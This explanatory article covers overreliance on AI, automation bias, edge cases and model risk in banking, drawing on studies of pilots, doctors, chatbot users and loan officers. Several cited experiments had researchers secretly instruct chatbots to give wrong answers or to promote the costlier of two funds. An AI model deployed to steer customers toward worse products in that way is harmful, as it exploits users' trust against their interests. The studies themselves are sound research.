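# Overreliance on AI and rushed deployment in companies, especially in finance

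## What do overreliance, edge cases and model risk mean?

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting a system's output when it is wrong and the user could have found that out. Psychologists began studying the tendency behind it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and the same questions now arise in hospitals, banks and other places where software advises people. Rushed deployment occurs when a company puts a system into use before testing how it behaves in rare conditions.

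In finance the two failings can combine. Banks and investment firms use models to grant loans, trade shares, measure risk and look for signs of crime. When a model has been accurate for years, staff have good reason to trust it, and managers have little reason to pay for more tests. The firm can then lose a lot of money by relying on that model, either within an hour or during a recession.

An imaginary bank that offers personal loans can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Its software scores each application using the form and the applicant's credit history, recommends approval or rejection, and flags applications that look fraudulent. A loan officer sees the recommendation, has the applicant's payslips and bank statements on file, and approves or rejects the loan. This software is *decision support*, which means it recommends, scores or predicts while a person makes the final decision.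 The officer performs *human review*, a step in which a person can accept, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect.

### Bad advice taken, good advice refused

Suppose a clerk types an applicant's monthly income as 42,000 instead of 4,200, and the model recommends a large loan. The officer approves it without opening the payslip on file, which shows the true figure. This kind of overreliance is called an *error of commission*, which means acting on a wrong recommendation.

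Another applicant has doctored a bank statement, and the closing balance for March does not match the opening balance for April. Because the fraud check does not flag it, the officer assumes the statement is genuine and approves the loan. This is an *error of omission*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

The opposite mistake is *underreliance*, rejecting a system's output when it is right. Suppose the model recommends a loan to a freelance translator whose income varies from month to month but easily covers the repayments. The officer distrusts irregular earnings and turns her down. The bank loses a good customer and will probably never find out, because nobody sees how a refused loan would have turned out.

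Researchers define overreliance differently. *Overreliance on AI*, by the Microsoft researchers Passi and Vorvoreanu, defines it as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term for any reliance on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, including handing it decisions it should not make. The definition at the start of this section is narrower because it requires that the person could have discovered the error. If the payslip had shown the same wrong figure, the officer would still have made a bad loan, but it would not have counted as overreliance.

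That condition affects which remedies can work. An officer who sees only a score, with no file and forty seconds per case, cannot catch the typing error, even after a training course. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied computer support in health care, objected to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. They argued that it can misdescribe why people err, and that the favoured responses, training and changes of procedure, don't address some of the causes.

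In lending, advice is wrong when it conflicts with what the evidence supported at the time, so a bad outcome alone does not show that the advice was wrong. If 95 in 100 similar borrowers repay, a recommendation to lend can be sound even if the borrower later loses her job and defaults.

### From the cockpit to AI advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour automated output and discount evidence against it. The idea grew out of work on flight decks, where computers were taking over tasks such as route planning and fault detection. *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reported a simulation in which pilots had to deal with an engine problem. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and three quarters of the pilots complied, although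 other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues then gave the phenomenon its standard description in *Automation Bias*, their 1998 study of professional airline cockpits. They described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The pilot relies on the automated message instead of checking the instruments, and so makes an error of commission by following a wrong message or an error of omission by missing a problem when no message comes.

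Having a computer aid can make people miss things they would otherwise notice. Skitka tested this in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, by giving students a simplified flight task, some with a monitoring aid that announced events and some without. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, against 0.2 for students without it, even though they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. So the omissions came from having the aid, not from general inattention due to tiredness or boredom. Errors of commission cannot occur without an aid, since there is no recommendation to follow.

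Jovchevski and his co-authors distinguish two forms of automation bias that the older definition combined. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting available evidence, like the officer who never opens the payslip. In the strong form, the person has seen contrary evidence and follows the system anyway, like an officer who reads "4,200", supposes that the computer must have better information, and approves. They regard the weak form as closer to negligence and the strong form as deference. A rule that officers must open every file would address the first officer's mistake but not the second's. Jovchevski and his co-authors also note the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. This leads to underreliance.

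Researchers have since applied the concept to AI advice, where the system offers a judgement rather than just an alarm. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside the image. They counted a case as automation bias only when wrong advice led an expert to change a correct estimate, which happened about 7 per cent of the time. The pathologists had no other task to do at the same time. Automation bias can therefore appear when people have only one task, as a loan officer usually does, although earlier theory had tied it mainly to divided attention.

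### Why accepting good advice is not overreliance

An officer who accepts every recommendation may be doing very well. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with about 84 for students without it, because the aid was usually right. Reliance is a fault only when the advice is bad, so *Appropriate Reliance on Generative AI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) defines the goal as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

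We can therefore learn little from how often a person agrees with a system. Suppose the loan model is wrong on six of 100 applications, and a loan officer could detect each error from the file. One officer accepts all 100 recommendations and is right 94 times. A colleague catches all six errors but also overrules six good recommendations, so she is also right 94 times. A manager who looks only at accuracy would treat them alike, even though he overrelied on the model six times and she underrelied on it six times.

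Even a count of errors can mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lists the eight ways a first opinion, a piece of advice and a final decision can combine. The table applies this scheme to the loan officer. The "simple count" uses only the advice and the final decision. The "stricter count", which researchers have used since 2023, includes only cases where the officer's first opinion differed from the model's advice.

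| Officer's first view | Model's advice | Final decision | Simple count | Stricter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Wrongly kept own view |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Rightly took the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Wrongly took the advice |
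| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Rightly kept own view |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out |

The stricter count is needed because the last row includes both officers who studied the file and officers who clicked "approve" without paying attention. With a good model and a competent officer, that row will be by far the most common. Likewise, in the first row, the officer would have made the same mistake without the model. Only a disagreement shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad, and it can be observed only if the officer's opinion is recorded before the recommendation appears. Of the 22 experiments, 20 did this.

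### Edge cases and distribution shift

An *edge case* is an input or condition so rare that the test data contain few or no examples of it. At the bank, it might be a ship's engineer who earns nothing for four months of the year and is paid in a foreign currency for the other eight. If the bank's records include two such borrowers among 200,000, testing on those records can't show how well the model will score the next one.

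Any one kind of edge case hardly matters to the bank, but all of them together, called the *long tail*, may matter a good deal. If there are 1,000 kinds and each turns up once in 10,000 applications, roughly one application in ten is an edge case.

*Distribution shift* is a change that makes the cases a model is used on differ from those it was built and tested on. Each applicant may still look ordinary. Suppose the bank's data come from years when jobs were plentiful, and then unemployment doubles. The forms look the same as before, but an applicant with a given income and credit history is now more likely to default. The mix of applicants can also change while the economy stays the same, for example if the bank starts advertising to students. Distribution shift and edge cases overlap, since a shift can make a rare case common, as when a slump increases the number of borrowers who have just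 lost their jobs. They still call for different precautions, because an officer may spot the ship's engineer from an unusual application but cannot tell from a single form that the whole economy has changed.

### Model risk and the basic controls

*Model risk* is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. The term comes from banking. In 2011 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued guidance that attributed this risk to fundamental errors in a model and to people misusing or misunderstanding a sound one. The Federal Reserve replaced that guidance in April 2026 with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the point that a fundamentally sound model can carry high risk when misused. For example, a score that is excellent at predicting repayment of car loans may be unreliable when a manager applies it to small businesses.

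Overreliance is also a form of model risk. If the officer accepts the mistyped income without checking it, the model's calculation is still correct for the figure it received. The loss comes from how the officer used the result, so a bank that examines only the mathematics of its models will not find the problem.

Several controls come up often in discussions of model risk. *Validation* is a check, by people independent of the builders, that a model is sound and fit for its use. A *staged release* uses a system on a small share of cases first and expands only if the results hold up; the bank might let the new model score one application in fifty for six months. A *kill switch* stops a system at once, either by hand or when a set limit is crossed, such as when a day's approvals reach twice the usual number. Human review is also a control, but automation bias can make it ineffective even while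 the officer is still reviewing applications.

### Four kinds of system

The documented failures involve four kinds of system, which go wrong in different ways: fixed rules, statistical models, machine learning and language models. People often call any computer failure at a bank an "AI failure".

Fixed rules are instructions that a programmer wrote out in full, such as "Reject if repayments exceed 40 per cent of income". The same input always gives the same answer, and the software does not learn from data. It can fail because a rule is wrong, because someone forgot to remove old code, or because no rule covers the situation.

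A statistical model is a formula whose general shape people choose and whose numbers they estimate from past cases. Lenders have long used logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. A toy version for the chance of default could be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −4 + 3 × (debt payments as a share of income) + 0.8 × (missed payments).

An applicant who spends half her income on debt and has missed no payments has z = −2.5 and a default risk of about 8 per cent. One missed payment raises z to −1.7 and the risk to about 15 per cent. Anyone can see how much each factor contributes. But the weights reflect the years the data came from and may fit other years badly.

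In machine learning, an algorithm works out much of the shape of the relationship from examples. It might combine hundreds of small decision trees and find that missed payments matter mainly among borrowers with several credit cards. This often improves predictions, but it makes the model harder to inspect and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs harder to predict. There is no sharp line between machine learning and statistics, and machine learning textbooks usually include logistic regression.

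The bank could use a language model to summarise an applicant's file or to answer customers' questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report* that developers may train a model to predict the next word, while they want a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and that the two aims only partly align. A summary can therefore state an income that appears nowhere in the file, in the same fluent prose as the correct figures around it. Such a mistake is harder for the officer to notice than an absurd score.

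The differences affect supervision as well as repair, because the 2026 US guidance covers statistical models and most machine learning but not simple rule-based software or generative AI, which includes language models.

### Three faults behind "inadequate testing"

Suppose the bank's loan model does badly in a recession and newspapers report the losses. Commentators will blame inadequate testing, which could mean any of three different things happened.

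In one case, nobody tested the model. After a competitor began to offer instant decisions, the developers finished the model on a Friday and the bank began using it the following Monday. Moving quickly is not necessarily reckless. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent. It says sound practice includes telling the people involved about the model's limitations and choosing suitable controls, such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. An early launch is a measured risk if the bank limits it to 200 small loans, for example, rather than its whole loan book.

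In another version of this example, the bank tested the model, but only on ordinary conditions. The developers set aside a fifth of the loans from five good years, and the model predicted those loans very well. That result was valid for good years but had no bearing on a recession, and testing on a sixth good year would have added little. Some gaps in testing are unavoidable. Bengio and colleagues observe that testing general-purpose AI before release cannot anticipate every way a system may fail. Testers can fairly be blamed only for leaving out a condition they could have foreseen. Any lender can foresee a recession, but it is much harder to blame anyone for missing a government payment holiday that makes struggling borrowers look punctual.

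In the remaining history, the validators ran the model on data from the last slump and recorded that it missed half the defaults, but the head of lending launched it anyway. More testing would have changed nothing, because the bank already had the information. It lacked a validator with the power to stop the launch. The 2026 guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critics with expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

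The test record usually shows which history applies, because it is either empty, favourable but narrow, or unfavourable. Some cases are mixed. For example, if a validator warns that the data contain no recession and a manager replies that there is no time to find data that do, the bank has both tested too narrowly and ignored a warning.

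## How often do people follow AI advice that is wrong, and why?

People who ask a chatbot for help with a hard question usually accept its answer, even when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often this happens by secretly controlling whether the chatbot answered correctly. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and registered their predictions and analysis methods in advance.

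The participants worked on seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Some participants had access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore on each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer about half of the time and the tempting wrong answer otherwise, with a short explanation in both cases.

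### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

In the first experiment, the 121 people without a chatbot answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. The 238 people with one answered 71 per cent correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did, they followed its correct answers 93 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 80 per cent of the time.

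The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm. People without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so many who followed bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before consulting the chatbot, so the stricter count, which includes only cases where the person first disagreed with the advice, is not possible. For every 100 questions on which the chatbot was wrong, people consulted and followed it on about 42, and the number of correct answers fell by about 14. This suggests that the advice replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in roughly a third of those 42 cases.

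The second experiment tested time pressure on 485 people, some of whom had only 30 seconds per question. The third tested motivation on 450 people. Some of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. Participants in both experiments also answered one question without the chatbot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Its last two columns cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

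| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| 30 seconds per question | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2 | 84.8 | 40.6 |

A time limit made people less accurate in every column, but it did not make them more likely to accept bad advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 75 per cent of the time without the limit and 72 per cent with it.

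Pay and feedback had a clearer effect. With both, people rejected 42 per cent of wrong answers, up from 20 per cent. Shaw and Nave always combined the two, so the improvement could come from either or both. This matters to banks, which can easily pay for accuracy but may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

Pay and feedback improved accuracy more when people worked alone than when the chatbot was wrong. Across all participants in the third experiment, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 points with pay and feedback and about 12 points without them, compared with working alone. The drop was larger with pay and feedback because people got more answers right on their own, even though they also resisted bad advice more often.

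### Share prices and index funds

Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. As Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, each person looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed the question in small groups, while others consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts were more accurate.

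The finding about accuracy rests on one share in one month. If Nvidia's price had jumped, the same optimism would have made the ChatGPT users' forecasts look accurate. The shift towards optimism is more likely to recur, because language models seem to be optimistic in general. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that the models' forecasts were optimistic and put too much weight on recent returns, although returns tend to reverse over short periods. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, careful prompting only modestly reduces the excess weight on recent returns. The executives' experiment shows that AI advice can sway a business judgement, but it is not a clean test of overreliance, because they had no way to check a future price.

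A choice with a provably better answer makes a cleaner test. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, an experiment from the University of Bayreuth, offered people two funds that tracked the same invented share index and differed only in their fees. Each participant first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3 per cent of the final value. The payout was

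final value = (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index.

Growth is the same for both funds, so which one pays more depends only on the fees. For someone who invests 50 units per period, fund A gives 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 before growth and fund B gives 44 × 0.97 = 42.7. For 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Fund A is better up to 66 units and fund B is better from 67. Participants saw the fees before they chose and could have worked out which fund was better, so accepting wrong advice here counts as overreliance.

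In one experiment, 64 per cent of 300 participants chose the better of two funds without advice. Another 600 first chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, 87 per cent chose correctly, but when it promoted the worse one, only 34 per cent did. A further 600 were told that the chatbot came from their bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, could earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. The researchers expected this warning to make people more sceptical, but the corresponding figures were 90 and 35 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from the results without it.

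Human advisers who earned a commission for steering people to one fund also succeeded, though less often than chatbots. When lay advisers promoted the better fund, 80 per cent of participants chose correctly, compared with 49 per cent when they promoted the worse one. For advisers who said they worked in the profession, the figures were 82 and 38 per cent. Only 200 participants dealt with these professionals, and the difference between professionals and chatbots when promoting the worse fund was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a chatbot can be more persuasive than amateurs, but weak evidence that it can be more persuasive than professionals.

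The chatbot gave bad advice because of its instructions. When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99 per cent of 1,000 trials. The results apply most directly to a firm that instructs its assistant to sell a product, and less directly to a model that makes an unintended mistake. In both cases, the customer receives a well-argued but wrong recommendation and has to notice the flaw.

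### Does expertise protect people?

Among the Bayreuth participants who invested 67 units or more, 88 per cent chose the better fund without help, but only about 48 per cent did so when a chatbot argued for the worse one. Greubel and colleagues point out that these people may simply have picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which is the better choice for large amounts. Their success therefore does not prove that they understood the problem, and trained professionals offer a better test.

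*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

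If those scores average all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the group given bad advice scored about 28 points lower on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. It also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped, but bad advice still lowered the trained doctors' scores.

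Consultants showed a similar weakness in a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG. On a business problem beyond the abilities of GPT-4, which is now an old model, those who used it performed 23 per cent worse than those who did not. On a creative task that suited the model, users performed 40 per cent better, and they did best when they did not edit its output.

These results seem to conflict with *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on how people use AI to analyse data. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task that resembled their own work, researchers found much weaker automation bias or none. Ziadeh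 and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no incentive to check the AI's advice.

Their explanation is plausible, but the online workers had less knowledge, less motivation and often harder tasks than the experts, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Weaker bias can still cause errors. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one about 7 per cent of the time. That figure is not comparable with the 80 per cent in the puzzle experiment, because it leaves out anyone who was already wrong.

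Experts may also relax their scrutiny of AI only for certain errors. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a 2026 experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a student's work with an incorrect grade. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades at similar rates, but teachers corrected overly harsh grades less often when they believed an AI was responsible. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, thinks people interpret strictness in a machine as competence. If loan officers react the same way, they may be less likely to correct an AI's wrongful rejections than its wrongful approvals.

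Loan officers are experts doing their own job, which should reduce automation bias. But Ziadeh and Knoche also found that most studies showing the bias involved predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present, and a loan decision depends on a prediction. Field studies of loan officers and bank advisers test for the bias more directly.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

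A person who doubts an answer can also decline to give one. A loan officer, for instance, can ask for more documents or refer the case to a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes people less willing to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

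In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3 per cent. This was the widest gap in five experiments. In the other four, people with no money at stake declined 17 to 36 per cent of the questions without AI and 1 to 6 per cent with it. The drop was just as large when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as it does in many search engines and office programs.

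People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. With no money at stake, they answered 9 per cent correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without AI. Some participants must have given up an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly, because wrong advice could not have reduced the number of correct answers if they had consulted the AI only when they had no idea.

In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". On those terms, answering makes money on average only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded people of the terms before every question, those with AI still said "I don't know" to only 8 per cent of the questions and answered 16 per cent correctly. These averages imply a loss of about 6 cents per question, though they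 could have broken even by saying "I don't know" to all six questions. People without AI said "I don't know" to 41 per cent, answered 27 per cent correctly and lost about half a cent per question. The sums are tiny, and larger ones might have made people more careful.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with using a tool for part of a task while continuing to think, as people do with a calculator. The experiments point to four likely causes of cognitive surrender, some better supported than others.

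People may follow wrong advice partly because accepting an answer takes less effort than working one out. In the film experiments, participants asked for advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, but on only 4.5 when money was at stake, which suggests that they had been asking partly out of convenience. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they enjoy demanding thought did better on questions where the chatbot was wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people lean more on AI when a task contains more information. But saved effort can't be the whole explanation. A 30-second limit should make a shortcut more attractive, yet it did not make people follow wrong answers more often, and the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case.

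Fluent and confident wording probably makes a wrong answer more convincing. Greubel and colleagues investigated why their chatbot persuaded more people than human advisers did. The chatbot and the human advisers exchanged about the same number of messages with each participant, and the types of argument the chatbot used did not explain its advantage. The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. The chatbot's conversations averaged 6.2 and the humans' 4.7. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, the difference in success between chatbot and humans shrank from 12 points to 2, although 6 points remained in another version of the analysis.

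One weakness of this evidence is that the same model wrote the chatbot's half of the conversations and rated them, so its ratings may favor its own style. A firmer test would give people the same wrong answer in confident and hesitant versions, but none of these experiments did that. Marcoccia and colleagues also suspect fluency, but acknowledge that their data cannot separate its effect from the effects of trust or the wish to save effort.

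A third cause is trust that people bring from earlier experience. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. The chatbot was wrong half of the time and most participants received no feedback, so they had little basis for forming that trust during the session and must have brought it with them. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when 295 people tried to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, using guidance that was right only half of the time. People with a more positive attitude to AI did worse when they thought the guidance came from AI, but trust in humans made no difference among those who thought it came from humans.

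These are correlations, and people who trust AI may differ in other ways. The experiments also provide little evidence about how trust grows, since each participant used the system only once. A loan officer who has seen a model succeed for three years has much better grounds for trusting it than someone who started using a chatbot ten minutes ago, and so has less reason to review the next loan file personally.

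Access to AI also makes people more confident, which removes doubt that would otherwise prompt them to check. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77 per cent with the chatbot and 65 per cent without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third, which measured confidence after every question, people felt about equally sure whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. The effect was larger in the film experiments, where confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among people with no money at stake. The executives who consulted ChatGPT became more likely to forecast Nvidia's price to the decimal, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence, though some may just have copied the precision of ChatGPT's figures.

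Accepting the AI's answer may make people confident, rather than the other way round. Either way, this is a problem for banks that ask officers to refer cases they feel unsure about, because an officer who has just read a wrong but convincing recommendation may not feel unsure.

### What puzzles and trivia can show about paid work

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does so in a particular job. Participants had a few cents at stake, little or no training in the task and no manager who would ask about a mistake. A loan officer can consult the applicant's file and has a reputation to protect, which should help her catch errors. But she may review dozens of applications a day, and she seldom finds out quickly that she was wrong, whereas some participants received feedback after every puzzle.

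Planted errors are also much more frequent than errors in the systems a bank would normally use. The advice was wrong about half of the time in the puzzle experiments, in three of six cases for the affected doctors, and almost always in the film experiments. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried their film questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly, but all of them failed on the hardest question.

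People would usually benefit from following the AI if it made fewer errors. The results of Shaw and Nave's first experiment imply that the chatbot needed to be right only about 36 per cent of the time for its users to do as well as people without one. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have answered about 69 per cent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46 per cent without it.

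These experiments could understate how often people follow wrong advice from a system that seldom fails. People who check a system that is wrong once in 50 cases will usually find nothing and may stop looking, whereas they would soon find a mistake if it were wrong half of the time. Skitka's flight experiment used a more realistic rate of six failures in 100 events, and students with the aid still missed far more of those six than students without it. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

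Even a low error rate can be expensive in finance, because a mistake can lose much more than a correct decision earns. If a bank earns £300 on a sound loan and loses £9,000 on a bad one, for example, it needs the profit from 30 sound loans to cover each bad loan that an officer approves on the model's advice.

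## Do bankers who review AI recommendations make better decisions?

Bankers who review AI recommendations make better decisions than the AI alone only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In lending studies, loan officers did best when they had information the model lacked. They did worse when they had personal ties to the borrower, had fallen behind their colleagues or were working during the busiest hours.

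### The arithmetic of human review

For a yes/no decision, such as whether to grant a loan, three rates determine whether human review reduces errors. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *a* the share of its wrong advice that the officer accepts, and *r* the share of its right advice that she rejects. Rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer when there are only two options, and rejecting right advice always gives the wrong one. The error rate after review is therefore

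errors after review = e × a + (1 − e) × r.

Without review the error rate is e, so review lowers errors only if

e × (1 − a) > (1 − e) × r.

The left side is the mistakes the officer catches and the right side is the mistakes she adds.

Suppose the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and the officer accepts 80 per cent of its wrong recommendations and rejects 7 per cent of its correct ones. The last two figures come from Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, so they illustrate the formula but are weak evidence of how real loan officers behave. In 1,000 applications, the AI makes 50 mistakes. The officer corrects 10 of them and accepts 40, but also overturns about 67 of the 950 correct recommendations, which raises the error rate from 5 per cent to about 10.7 per cent.

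She reduces errors only if more than half of her overrides are right. In this example, only 10 of about 77 are. This is hard to achieve with an accurate model, because nearly every recommendation she could overturn is correct. With the same habits, she would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 26 per cent of the time.

Counting errors ignores what each one costs. The bank in the earlier example earns £300 on a sound loan and loses £9,000 on a bad one. Suppose all 50 of the model's mistakes are recommendations to lend to people who will default, and the officer overrules it only by refusing loans. She stops 10 bad loans, which saves £90,000, and turns away 67 good customers, which costs about £20,000. The bank is about £70,000 better off, even though the number of errors has risen from 50 to 107.

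The result changes if she overrules the model only by approving people it wanted to refuse. Suppose all 50 of its mistakes are refusals of sound borrowers. She approves 10 of them, which earns £3,000, but also lends to 67 people the model was right to refuse, which costs about £600,000. A bank therefore needs to know whether its officers' overrides are approvals or refusals, as well as how many are right. The bank's accounts also leave out the harm to sound borrowers who are refused.

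### When officers know something the model does not

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. In all four combinations, the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

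The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the gains came from fairly few cases, in which evaluators corrected specific mistakes. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. The corrections mainly reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing risky approvals, so the evaluators did not just relax the standard for everyone.

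Evaluators overrode the algorithm more accurately when its recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons it gave. For example, it might recommend refusing an applicant but list a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons, which gives the loan officer a specific reason to look again. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more accurate but not much more frequent. When evaluators merely judged applications differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more often without improving the results.

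An earlier experiment showed that discretion helps with some borrowers and not others. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. A neural network gave each customer a score and a suggested credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower the suggestion, and compared how the two groups' customers later paid.

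Lenders with the slider departed further from the model's suggestions, and the credit risk of their portfolios improved relative to the other group. But the improvement came only from private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For public companies and private ones with a social media presence, the two groups did equally well, apparently because the model could extract enough from public information to make the lenders' own knowledge redundant.

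At a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought officers back, partly because a new cap on interest rates stopped the system from charging risky borrowers enough to cover the risk. The company also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, about which the available data might be less informative.

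In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI, a machine learning system, uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour and then makes the final decision.

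The officers lent on much more generous terms than the AI recommended. On average, they lent 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, at an interest rate of 14.5 per cent instead of 18.2, for about 25 months instead of 17. The AI had recommended refusing 61 per cent of the loans in the sample. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, about 1,044 more than the researchers estimated it would have earned on the AI's terms.

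Results varied widely around that average. Officers improved the estimated profit on 57 per cent of the loans and reduced it on 43 per cent. Compared with the AI's terms, the worst decisions lost 23.6 per cent of the amount lent and the best gained 11.4 per cent, even with extreme values capped.

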